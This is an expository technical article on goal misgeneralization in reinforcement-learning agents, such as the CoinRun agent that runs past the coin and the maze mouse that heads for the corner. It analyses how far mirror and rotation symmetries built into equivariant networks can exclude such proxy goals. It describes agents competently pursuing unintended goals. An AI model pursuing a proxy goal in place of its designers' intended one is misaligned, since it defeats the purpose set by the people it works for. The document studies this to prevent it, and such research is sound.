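# Can symmetries built into an agent's architecture rule out some kinds of goal misgeneralization?

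## Proxy goals and symmetry: the background

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. Most work on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The failure can occur even when the designer has specified the reward correctly, because pursuing other goals, called proxy goals, may earn about the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in every situation the agent encounters in training. Once the setting changes, pursuing a proxy goal leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended one.

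Equivariant neural networks come from a separate line of research. Their designers fix in advance how the output must change when the input changes in certain ways, such as when an image is mirrored or rotated by ninety degrees. This constraint prevents the network from computing some functions, and so rules out some behaviours for an agent that runs on it, possibly including some misgeneralized ones. Experiments on equivariant agents have mostly measured learning speed and reward, and seldom which goal the agents learned, so much of the answer has to come from definitions.

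### States, actions and rewards in a maze

Procgen is a suite of video games that generates new levels on demand. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes one of these games, in which a mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze and earns a reward when it reaches the only piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. A level is one generated maze, including the mouse's starting position and the location of the cheese.

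A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. An action is a move. The transition probabilities give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action (a step into an open square succeeds, a step into a wall changes nothing), and the reward function assigns a number to each step. These elements make up a Markov decision process (MDP), together with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The maze qualifies because the agent sees all of it at every step, as a 64×64 image, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022).

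A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. At a junction, for example, it might assign 0.9 to right and 0.1 to up. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network so that its policy collects more discounted reward on the training levels. Proxy goals can arise because no reward depends directly on what the policy would do in a maze that training does not generate.

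### The 2022 definition

Most later work starts from the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022). A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in a new setting, but some reward function explains its behaviour there better than assuming it has no goal.

To make the second clause exact they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where the policy went. An "agent" pursues some reward function R. A "device" is a policy d that nobody optimized for anything, a plain table from observations to actions. Each explanation averages over its possibilities, weighted by a prior η:

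P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger than the second on average over the trajectories the policy produces in the new setting.

They tested this on a 20×20 grid with scripted trajectories. In one case, the goal had moved, but the policy still took the shortest path to the old goal square. The negative log-probability (lower is better) was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the policy was almost certainly an agent. In another case, the policy imitated a learner that had memorized a single route and moved at random whenever it was off that route. The negative log-probability was 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the probability of an agent fell to about 7%. This second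 failure is a loss of capability, the ordinary way learned systems fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and the definition rightly excludes it.

A third policy found the goal wherever it was, and scored 10.5 against 30.5. It therefore also counts as an agent, as it should, so comparing likelihoods doesn't distinguish it from the misgeneralizing policy. Only the clause about low reward does, and that clause is imprecise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the definition formalizes goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation also becomes intractable in large environments. For their trained agents, they instead name a plausible proxy goal and check whether the behaviour fits it.

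Capability failures need to be distinguished from goal misgeneralization because the same improvement to an agent can reduce the first and worsen the second. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also make competence central to their account, in which the learned program competently pursues an undesired goal. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, illustrate the distinction with an agent that plans using two learned models, one of what its actions lead to and one of how much reward each outcome brings. A better model of consequences should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, it also lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong thing. This matters for symmetry because the usual case for equivariant networks is that they generalize better, and better generalization of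 skill doesn't help if the agent has learned the wrong goal.

### CoinRun and the corner maze

Langosco and colleagues used the same architecture for all the agents they trained on Procgen games. A convolutional network processed the screen image and fed an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The agents had no memory of earlier frames. Unless they say otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm.

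In CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin pays 10, everything else pays 0, and reaching the coin ends the episode. In training the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test it sits at a random accessible place. The trained agent crosses the test levels with its skills intact and mostly ignores the coin, running on to the end of the level. (Adding some levels with randomly placed coins to the training set makes this rarer.)

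Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent that runs to the end was moving right or heading for the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, however, assigned its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the policy and the critic learned different proxies, even though they shared convolutional layers and were trained together on the same levels.

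The second experiment uses the maze, modified so that the cheese is always in the top right corner during training. In the test, the cheese is at a random spot, as in the original game. The mouse passes it by and goes to the top right corner.

The agents' behavior is somewhat more mixed than that summary suggests. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these maze agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, the agent reached the cheese about 70% of the time. Three distances (corner to cheese, and fork to cheese both in steps and in a straight line) predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Roughly, the same network goes to the cheese when the cheese is near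 and to the corner otherwise. A proxy goal therefore describes how an agent behaves over some range of levels, and one agent may mix several.

Langosco and colleagues sort their failures into four types:

- Directional proxies. The agent learns a direction of movement, as the CoinRun actor does.
- Location proxies. The agent learns a place: the corner of the maze, or the end wall in the case of the CoinRun critic.
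- Observation ambiguity. Several visible features mark the goal object in training and later separate, as when a mouse trained on a yellow line must choose between a yellow gem and a red line.
- Instrumental goals. The agent learns to pursue something that is useful only as a means, such as keys in a game that rewards opening chests.

The types of proxy goal differ in whether they depend on space. Mirroring the screen changes a direction or a place, but not "yellow" or "key".

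Empirical study of goal misgeneralization began with these experiments. Informal discussion of the problem went back to at least 2016, and an earlier version of the same paper used the term "objective robustness failure" before "goal misgeneralization" was adopted from Shah and colleagues. The coin is still the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how an AI model comes to have unintended goals. The report describes the agent as heading for the coin's old location, but the permeable wall suggests that "keep right" is more accurate. Newer work trains many more agents and tries to predict their goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through over 100 training pipelines, some with two stages, and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar maze environments. Nothing in training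 specified how the agents should choose between two new objects, yet their choices were so consistent that a single score per object correctly predicted, about 90% of the time, which object in a held-out pair an agent would favour. Values learned in the first stage often persisted after the second.

### Why the choice falls to inductive bias

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills; otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences and fails in a new setting. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new setting. The second condition follows from the set-up, since a policy that earned high reward in training can only have been pursuing something that correlated with reward there.

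Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Meeting both doesn't guarantee goal misgeneralization, because the agent may still learn the intended goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-distinguishing level as one where every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls clearly short on the true goal. Every training level in the corner maze is non-distinguishing, because the cheese is always in the corner and the shortest way to one is the shortest way to the other. Training on more of these levels would therefore add no evidence for the cheese over the corner.

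Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies on all the training distributions, but on some other distribution every optimal policy for the second goal does very badly by the first. If the training procedure may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that misgeneralizes. The lemma concerns what training can produce, not how likely it is, as do the theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who say they do not model inductive bias.

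Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning system to one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. Its sources include the optimization algorithm, the starting weights and the network's architecture. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post on the CoinRun result, suggests that "go to the end of the level" should take fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end". That would leave more parameters free to vary, so the solutions that implement it would fill a larger region of the space that training searches. This is plausible, but the post reports no experiment. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

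Of these sources, the designer controls the architecture most directly. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) treats architecture as a type of inductive bias, with invariance and equivariance as its central properties. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, likewise describe equivariant networks as enforcing an inductive bias. An exact architectural constraint prevents the network from representing some functions, whatever the data, whereas a preference for simple solutions only makes some goals less likely and can be overcome by enough contrary evidence.

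### Symmetry in a mirrored maze

Reflecting a level of the maze game left to right mirrors the walls, mouse and cheese, so cheese at the top right moves to the top left. We write g for this reflection, gs for the reflected version of a state s, and ga for the action that matches a after reflection, with left and right swapped and up and down unchanged.

Transformations like this form groups. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2021) lists the four requirements. A group contains an identity, which changes nothing. Each member has an inverse that undoes it. Performing any two members in succession has the same effect as performing some single member (closure), and how a longer sequence is bracketed makes no difference (associativity). The reflection and the identity form a group, since reflecting twice restores the original. The four rotations of a square grid by multiples of 90 degrees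 form another, and the rotations and reflections of the square together form a group of eight.

The orbit of a state is the set of states that the group's transformations can turn it into. The orbit of a maze under reflection is the maze and its mirror image. Its orbit under the four rotations has up to four members. If the cheese starts in one corner, each of the four members has it in a different corner.

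A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group. The length of the shortest path from mouse to cheese is invariant, because mirroring the maze does not change it. A function is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right-hand side acts on outputs. The first step of the shortest path is equivariant, because mirroring the maze turns a step right into a step left. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves every output unchanged.

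For a policy, equivariance means

π(ga | gs) = π(a | s) for every g, s and a.

If the mouse goes right with probability 0.9 at some junction, it must go left with probability 0.9 at the same junction of the mirrored maze. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, introduce this condition with the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where the response to a pole falling left should mirror the response to one falling right. They build networks that satisfy the condition by construction and describe the benefit as a smaller space of possible policies. They measured learning speed, and their networks learned faster than unconstrained ones on the cart and pole, a grid world and the video game Pong.

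The condition suits a task whose rewards and transitions have the same symmetry, that is, R(gs, ga) = R(s, a), and likewise for the transition probabilities. The maze game with its cheese reward has this symmetry, because a mirrored step in a mirrored maze leads to the mirrored square, and reaching the cheese earns the same reward in both mazes. A reward for reaching the top right corner lacks it, because a path that earns the reward in the original maze leads, after reflection, to the top left corner and earns nothing. Yet in the training levels of the corner maze, every policy scores the same under both rewards.

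The mirrored training levels, with cheese at the top left, never occur in training either. An ordinary network's behaviour in them depends on how it generalizes, but once training has fixed an equivariant network's behaviour in the original levels, the equivariance condition fixes its behaviour in the mirrored ones too. If architecture is part of inductive bias, a symmetry might therefore rule out some proxy goals. The lemma of Friedl and colleagues leaves this possibility open. They count the architecture among the things that developers may change, and the lemma assumes that training may return any agent that fits the training levels, whereas training an equivariant network cannot produce one that breaks the condition. But the risk remains if even one misgeneralizing agent fits the training levels and obeys the condition.

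## How a symmetry is built into a policy

An equivariance constraint removes good policies as well as bad ones, so a designer needs some assurance that a good one remains. If the MDP is symmetric, at least one of its optimal policies is equivariant and therefore satisfies the constraint.

An MDP is symmetric under a group G if, for every transformation g in G, all states s and s′ and every action a,

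R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a).

The equations for P (how the world works) and R (what is worth doing) must both hold in every state, including states that never occur in training. In *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Walters and Platt (2022) call an MDP that meets both conditions group-invariant.

### Homomorphisms and lifting

A symmetric MDP poses the same problem several times over. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to remove the repetition with an MDP homomorphism, a map from one MDP onto another, usually smaller, that preserves rewards and transitions. It consists of a map σ from states to states and, for each state s, a map α_s from the actions available in s to the actions available in σ(s). With R′ and P′ for the smaller MDP, the conditions are

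R′(σ(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(σ(s′) | σ(s), α_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all states s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′).

The sum is there because several original states may merge into one, and then only the total probability of landing among them matters.

The action map depends on s because the same move may need a different translation in different places. In 2004 Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, illustrated this with a square grid whose goal is the north-east corner. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through that corner, so a cell A and its mirror image B can merge, with "east" in A counting as the same action as "north" in B. With one fixed translation of actions for the whole grid, no reduction would be possible. (The goal here is a corner, and its reward is symmetric all the same, because reflection in this diagonal leaves the corner where it is. The left–right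 reflection would move it.)

Any symmetry group yields a homomorphism that merges all the state–action pairs in an orbit into one. The merged pairs have the same reward, by the condition on R. The chance of reaching a given orbit of states is also the same from (s, a) as from (gs, ga), because g only shuffles the states within that orbit. Not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry group, as Ravindran and Barto note, so an abstraction learned from data may merge states that no symmetry relates.

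Once someone has solved the smaller MDP, lifting carries the solution back. A policy π′ for the smaller MDP becomes

π(a | s) = π′(α_s(a) | σ(s)) / n,

where n is the number of actions in s that α_s sends to the same action as a.

The 2001 paper gives an example with four states. From s₁, action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 0.8 and to s₃ with probability 0.2, and a₂ swaps these probabilities. In s₂, a₁ gives a reward of 0.8 and reaches the final state s₄ with probability 0.8, while a₂ gives a reward of 0.2 and reaches s₄ with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the agent returns to s₁. In s₃, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Exchanging s₂ with s₃ and a₁ with a₂ is therefore a symmetry, and merging orbits reduces eight state–action pairs to four. In the merged state {s₂, s₃}, the better action is the one with reward 0.8, which lifts to a₁ in s₂ and a₂ in s₃. In s₁, both actions have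 the same image, so the lifted policy gives each probability 0.5.

Ravindran and Barto proved, by induction on the number of steps left, that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy. With one step left, the value of an action is its reward, which the homomorphism preserves. Each further step adds a reward and the average value of the next states, and the homomorphism preserves both.

### Why an equivariant optimal policy exists

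Lifted policies are equivariant, because s and gs have the same image in the smaller MDP. Wang and colleagues also give a direct proof that does without the smaller MDP. Let Q*(s, a) be the largest expected discounted reward an agent can collect after taking action a in state s. With a discount factor γ below 1 and bounded rewards, Q* is the only bounded solution of the Bellman optimality equation

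Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Now pick any g and define Q̃(s, a) = Q*(gs, ga). Write the equation for the pair (gs, ga). Since g is reversible, gs′ runs through all the states as s′ does, and ga′ through all the actions, so

Q̃(s, a) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(gs′ | gs, ga) max Q̃(s′, a′)

= R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q̃(s′, a′).

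The two symmetry conditions imply that Q̃ solves the same equation as Q*, so they are equal, which means Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a). The best actions in gs are then exactly the transformed best actions in s, so a policy that chooses uniformly among the best actions is optimal and equivariant.

Other optimal policies may not be equivariant. If two routes to the cheese are equally short, a mouse that always breaks the tie by going right loses no reward, but its policy is not equivariant. An equivariant network cannot represent that policy, but it can still earn as much reward. In the rare maze that is its own mirror image, with mouse and cheese both on the axis, an equivariant policy must give left and right equal probability.

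*Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a symmetric MDP with a fixed number of steps, every equivariant policy has an invariant value function, and acting greedily on an invariant Q-function gives an equivariant policy. Designers therefore usually pair an equivariant actor with an invariant critic.

### MDP homomorphic networks

van der Pol and colleagues turned this theory into a recipe for building networks. A layer of a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W. Let L_g be the matrix that applies g to the input and K_g the matrix that applies it to the output. The layer is equivariant if

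K_g W = W L_g for every g in G.

The designer supplies L_g and K_g, and the recipe finds the matrices W that satisfy the equation.

**Averaging.** Take any W and compute

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g, summed over the |G| members of the group.

Each term in the average transforms the input, applies the layer and undoes the transformation on the output. The average always satisfies the equation, because one more transformation only reorders the terms. Averaging doesn't change a matrix that already satisfies the equation.

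Here is the calculation for a reflection and a very small layer. The layer scores the moves left and right using two inputs and a constant. The input l is 1 if the cheese lies to the mouse's left, r is 1 if it lies to the right, and each is otherwise 0. Suppose the weights are

left: 4l + 0r + 1

right: 2l + 6r + 5.

With the cheese on the right, the scores are 1 for left and 11 for right. With the cheese on the left, they are 5 for left and 7 for right, so the mouse prefers right either way. Equivariance requires the correct move to have the same probability in both cases, but a softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, gives it a probability above 0.99 when the cheese is on the right and about 0.12 when the cheese is on the left.

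The reflection swaps l with r and left with right, and leaves the constant alone. The reflected copy of the layer is

left: 6l + 2r + 5

right: 4r + 1,

and the average of the two layers is

left: 5l + r + 3

right: l + 5r + 3.

After averaging, the scores for left and right are 4 and 8 when the cheese is on the right, and 8 and 4 when it is on the left. The correct move has probability 0.98 in both cases. Averaging necessarily removes the constant advantage for right, which was 5 against 1. The attraction to cheese was already in the weights before averaging. If those weights had favored moving away from the cheese, the averaged layer would too, equally strongly whichever side the cheese was on.

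**Finding a basis.** Every allowed matrix for this layer has the form

left: pl + qr + t

right: ql + pr + t,

which leaves three free numbers where the unconstrained layer has six. In larger layers the pattern is hard to see, so van der Pol and colleagues find it numerically. They draw at least as many random matrices as the layer has weights, average each one over the group, and apply a singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that here extracts a smallest set of matrices V₁, …, V_r from which every allowed matrix can be built. The layer's weights are then

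W = c₁V₁ + … + c_rV_r,

and training adjusts only the coefficients c. No training data can push the layer out of the allowed set.

**Stacking.** Suppose that transforming the input of layer f₁ by L_g transforms its output by P_g, and that transforming the input of layer f₂ by P_g transforms its output by K_g. Then

K_g f₂(f₁(x)) = f₂(P_g f₁(x)) = f₂(f₁(L_g x)),

and the two layers together are equivariant. Between layers the networks apply a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero, one unit at a time. This does not disturb the symmetry as long as g merely makes hidden units change places, so van der Pol and colleagues choose hidden transformations of that kind. For the critic they let K_g do nothing, which makes its output invariant.

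### What the experiments measured

In the 2020 experiments, the symmetry in the task of balancing a pole on a cart was a reflection. The network receives the cart's position, the pole's angle and their velocities, and mirroring the scene reverses the signs of all four. In a 7×7 grid world where the agent has to catch a moving prey, the symmetries were rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and in Pong the symmetry was the flip that exchanges up and down. Van der Pol and colleagues compared the equivariant networks with ordinary networks and with networks built from random or deliberately asymmetric basis matrices, to check that the gain came from the symmetry and not from the use of a basis. The equivariant networks learned faster than both, over 15 to 25 random seeds per task. On the game Breakout, their advantage over an ordinary network was much smaller, even though the experimenters had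 removed two decorative blocks from the corners of the screen to make its states symmetric.

In Pong and Breakout, only the convolutional layers were equivariant. They were followed by ordinary layers, so the complete policy did not have to be equivariant. The Pong agents still learned faster, so faster learning is poor evidence that a network excludes any particular policy.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to the situation in the corner maze. They trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer, with the objects always in one orientation, and tested them with the objects in random orientations. Averaged over four runs, only the equivariant agent coped with the new orientations. As in the corner maze, the agents saw only one part of each orbit in training, and the constraint determined how the equivariant agent behaved on the rest. But the test measured only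 reward. An ordinary agent that failed may have lost its skill, or it may have reached competently for the place where the drawer had been in training. Only the second failure would be goal misgeneralization.

Recent agents have larger symmetry groups and harder tasks, and their designers still report mainly success rates and learning speed. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms that receive the goal as part of their input. The actor was equivariant and the critic invariant under eight rotations. After training on five recorded demonstrations of a reaching task, the equivariant agent succeeded in 90% of trials and the ordinary one in 57%. With ten demonstrations, the figures were 97% and 90%. On a pushing task with 50 demonstrations, they were 47% and 41%. An ordinary agent did best in one comparison, on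 a task called SawyerBin. Tangri and colleagues think this is because the goal's position hardly varied in that task, so rotation symmetry could contribute little.

How much faster an equivariant agent learns can depend heavily on the size of the symmetry group. In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a ring of N positions, which has N rotations. With five positions, the ordinary agent needed about 280 steps to learn the task and the equivariant one about 290. With 40 positions, the ordinary agent needed 177,334 steps and the equivariant one 2,157. Mazouz and colleagues also prove that, with equivariance, a standard upper bound on the number of poor episodes before an agent learns the ring task falls by a factor of N.

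### Standardizing the input instead

A designer can get an equivariant policy from an ordinary network by putting every input into a standard orientation first. Choose one representative from each orbit, for example the version of the maze with the cheese in the right half. Given a state s, find the transformation h that turns s into its representative, let the network choose an action b for hs, and perform h⁻¹b, the same action translated back. For the transformed state gs, the transformation hg⁻¹ leads to the same representative, so the network chooses the same b and the agent performs gh⁻¹b. That is the action equivariance requires. (If s is its own mirror image, more than one h will do, and the designer has to choose between them at random.)

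This makes the homomorphism explicit, since the network only has to solve the smaller MDP. Ravindran and Barto had already suggested something similar for their grid, which was to describe each cell and action relative to the diagonal. This roughly halves the number of states. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) extends the idea to environments that are symmetric only in places. It shares value estimates only between states whose symmetry has passed a check.

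Mazouz and colleagues compared the two methods on Rubik's cubes of different sizes, with ten random seeds each. The percentages are success rates.

| Cube | Ordinary network | Standardized input | MDP homomorphic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 4×4 | 61.7% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 5×5 | 42.7% | 83.7% | 81.0% |

The differences between the two symmetric methods are within the margin of error.

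The methods also exclude the same policies in principle. Standardizing always gives an equivariant policy, and adding the standardizing step to a policy that is already equivariant doesn't change it. But training may find different equivariant policies depending on the method. With the rule above, moving the cheese one column across the middle of the maze mirrors the network's whole input, and an ordinary network may respond quite differently to the two pictures. The network may also learn "go to the top right" in the standardized maze. In the original maze, this means going to the top corner on the cheese's side, which is equivariant and earns full reward in the corner-maze training levels.

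### The reward is part of the assumption

The constraint is guaranteed to preserve an optimal policy only if both the transitions and the reward are symmetric. Wang and colleagues argue that the transitions in their robot tasks are symmetric because the physics does not depend on the choice of reference frame. They have no such argument for the reward, so they choose one that is symmetric, and they name the need for a symmetric reward as a key limitation of the method. Cioba and colleagues also assume that the symmetries of both rewards and transitions are known in advance.

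Computing the symmetries of a given MDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, as Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*. Exact symmetry is also rare outside games and simulations. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) write in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* that physical dynamics, the limits of motors and the design of rewards usually break it, often only in some states. A policy can still be close to optimal when the violation is small. A bound proved by Ravindran and Barto implies that if the transitions match exactly, and no reward differs by more than K from the average reward used for its orbit, the lifted policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2K/(1 − γ).

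Whether a reward is symmetric also depends on what the transformation moves. Tangri and colleagues require the reward to stay the same when state, action and goal all rotate together. A target that stays fixed while everything else rotates breaks this condition. The corner reward in the maze fails for this reason, while the cheese reward meets the condition because the cheese rotates with the maze.

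The training levels of the corner maze do not distinguish a reward for reaching the cheese from a reward for reaching the top right corner. A designer who builds in the left–right reflection resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the intended reward is symmetric. If the designer had wanted the mouse to reach the top right corner, the same architecture would rule out that goal and leave the cheese as a proxy.

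## Which proxy goals an exact symmetry excludes

A policy with a built-in left–right reflection symmetry cannot head for the top right corner in every maze, because it would then have to head for the top left corner in every mirrored maze. This follows from the definition of equivariance alone, so it holds for every exactly equivariant network, whatever algorithm trained it. It doesn't determine whether the mouse will reach the cheese in any particular maze, because that depends on the levels the agent trained on.

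### The orbit argument

Let T be the set of situations that the agent meets in training. A situation is whatever the network receives as input, which for the maze agents is one picture of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In a game that generates its levels at random, it is convenient to count in T everything the training generator can produce. (This takes for granted that the agent copes with new levels of the familiar kind.) Let GT be the set of all transformed versions of these situations:

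GT = {gs : s in T, g in G}.

In the corner maze, T contains pictures with the cheese at the top right, and GT also contains their left–right mirror images, with the cheese at the top left. Applying two transformations from the group in succession is the same as applying a single one from it, so each orbit always lies either entirely inside GT or entirely outside it.

Inside GT, the agent's behaviour on T settles everything. Suppose two equivariant policies π and ρ agree on T. Every situation in GT has the form gs, with s in T, and every action has the form ga. Then

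π(ga | gs) = π(a | s) = ρ(a | s) = ρ(ga | gs),

so the two policies agree on GT as well.

Outside GT, training settles nothing and the symmetry settles very little. To see how little, build a policy there from scratch. Pick one representative r from each orbit and choose any action probabilities p for it, with one restriction: if a transformation k leaves r unchanged, then p must give the actions a and ka the same probability. For the rest of the orbit, set

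π(ga | gr) = p(a).

This construction is well defined. If two transformations g and h turn r into the same situation, so that gr = hr, then h⁻¹g leaves r unchanged, and the restriction ensures that g and h give the same probabilities there. The resulting policy is equivariant, and its construction did not use the agent's behaviour on T.

A network also has to be able to compute such a policy. Van der Pol and colleagues cite an earlier proof that equivariant networks are universal approximators, which means that large enough ones can come as close as desired to any function with the right symmetry. The network a designer trains may be too small to compute some of these policies, but its symmetry does not rule them out.

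Suppose that training succeeds, and that the intended goal and a proxy goal call for the same actions throughout T. In a level inside GT, the agent repeats its training behaviour in transformed form, so it will not follow the proxy if the proxy calls for anything else there. If the intended reward is symmetric, the agent's behaviour is also correct, because the best actions in gs are the transformed best actions in s. In a level outside GT, the agent may still follow the proxy, as long as it takes the transformed actions in the transformed level. The exception is situations that are their own mirror images, where the symmetry can restrict the agent's actions even outside GT.

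Outside GT, the symmetry forbids certain combinations of behavior. For example, the mouse cannot go to the top right in both a maze and its mirror image. But this doesn't reduce the number of mazes in which it can miss the cheese. It can go to the top right in one maze of each mirrored pair and to the top left in the other, missing the cheese in both. A proxy that refers to a fixed direction or place tends to have a similar counterpart that transforms with the level and fits the training levels equally well.

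### Situations that are their own mirror image

Outside GT, an exact symmetry restricts the agent only in situations that some transformation leaves unchanged. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) states the general lemma that an equivariant function's output must be at least as symmetric as its input. This means the function can send an input x to an output y only if every transformation that leaves x unchanged also leaves y unchanged.

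Their example is a particle whose energy at position x is

U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1 = (x² − 1)².

The energy is lowest at x = 1 and at x = −1. Suppose a network receives the formula and has to output the position of a minimum. Reflection leaves the formula unchanged but swaps 1 and −1, so a reflection-equivariant network cannot output either one. It returns their average, 0, which is a local maximum of the energy.

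A policy that outputs probabilities can give left and right a probability of one half each, but a robot whose network outputs a single steering angle cannot. If an obstacle is dead ahead and the ways round it on both sides are equally good, an exactly equivariant network of this second kind would steer straight at the obstacle. Xie and Smidt propose breaking the tie by feeding the network an extra input drawn at random from a suitably symmetric set. Each output can then be less symmetric than the original input, while the set of all possible outputs keeps the symmetry.

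This restriction applies only when a rotation other than the identity leaves the picture unchanged. Suppose the four rotations are built in and the mouse is in the centre of an open 5 by 5 grid with no cheese. Every rotation leaves this picture unchanged, so the mouse must move in each of the four directions with equal probability. This rules out "go top right", which requires the mouse to move only up or right. After the first step, only the identity leaves the picture unchanged, so the restriction no longer applies. The mouse may then go to the top right corner after a step to the right, provided that it goes to the top left corner after a step up, and likewise for the other two directions. It still ends in a corner, but the first step determines which one. Mazes with irregular walls contain hardly any situations where the restriction applies.

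### CoinRun with a reflection

In the CoinRun training levels, the agent starts at the left and the coin is at the right end. A network that is exactly equivariant under reflection and has learned to run right in these levels must run left in their mirror images, where the agent starts at the right and the coin is at the left end. It therefore cannot follow the rule "always go right" in both sets of levels.

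Mirror symmetry does not exclude the goal "go away from the start". In a mirrored level the start is on the other side, so the agent pursuing this goal runs the other way, and it earns full reward in every level of GT. The agents of Langosco and colleagues had no memory, so they could pursue this goal only if the current picture showed which way is onward. A character drawn facing the direction of its last step would be enough. If a picture had no such cue and was its own mirror image, the equivariant agent would have to run left and right with equal probability, and would lose time even in training. If a picture from one training level happened to be the mirror image of a picture from another, the agent would have to run left, the wrong way, in one of them.

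Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels where the start stayed at the left but the coin was placed at random. In every level in GT, the coin lies at the end opposite the start, because reflection preserves this arrangement. A level with the usual start and a coin halfway along is therefore outside GT, as is its mirror image, and an equivariant agent may run past the coin in both. On the test levels, "away from the start" and "right" produce the same run, so the constraint does not rule out the failure that Langosco and colleagues observed.

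The permeable wall doesn't distinguish these two rules either, since an agent that runs away from its start would also pass through the wall and keep going. A level with the start on the right would distinguish them. The constraint restricts the critic's proxy, the end wall, even less. A reflection-invariant critic can value the end wall just as highly, as long as it treats left and right end walls alike.

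### An open grid with rotations

The 5 by 5 grid is small enough to count the cases. The mouse starts in the centre, the cheese always lies in the top right corner in training, and the network is equivariant under the four rotations. GT then contains levels with the cheese in each of the four corners, and in all of them the mouse must go to the cheese. "Go top right" fails in three of the four, so the constraint excludes it. "Go to the corner nearest the cheese" works in all four and turns with the grid, so it survives. (Cheese straight above, below or beside the centre is equally near to two corners. The rule can choose whichever comes next counter-clockwise, and this choice also turns with the grid.)

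Suppose the cheese can be on any of the 24 squares other than the centre. A mouse that always goes to the top right ends on the cheese in 1 case, and a mouse that goes to the corner nearest the cheese does so in 4. The rotations sort the 24 squares into six orbits of four, and an equivariant mouse that never chooses at random reaches the cheese on either all four squares of an orbit or none of them. Training ensures that it reaches the cheese in the corners, which form one orbit. Among the other 20 squares, the number on which it reaches the cheese can be any multiple of four from 0 to 20.

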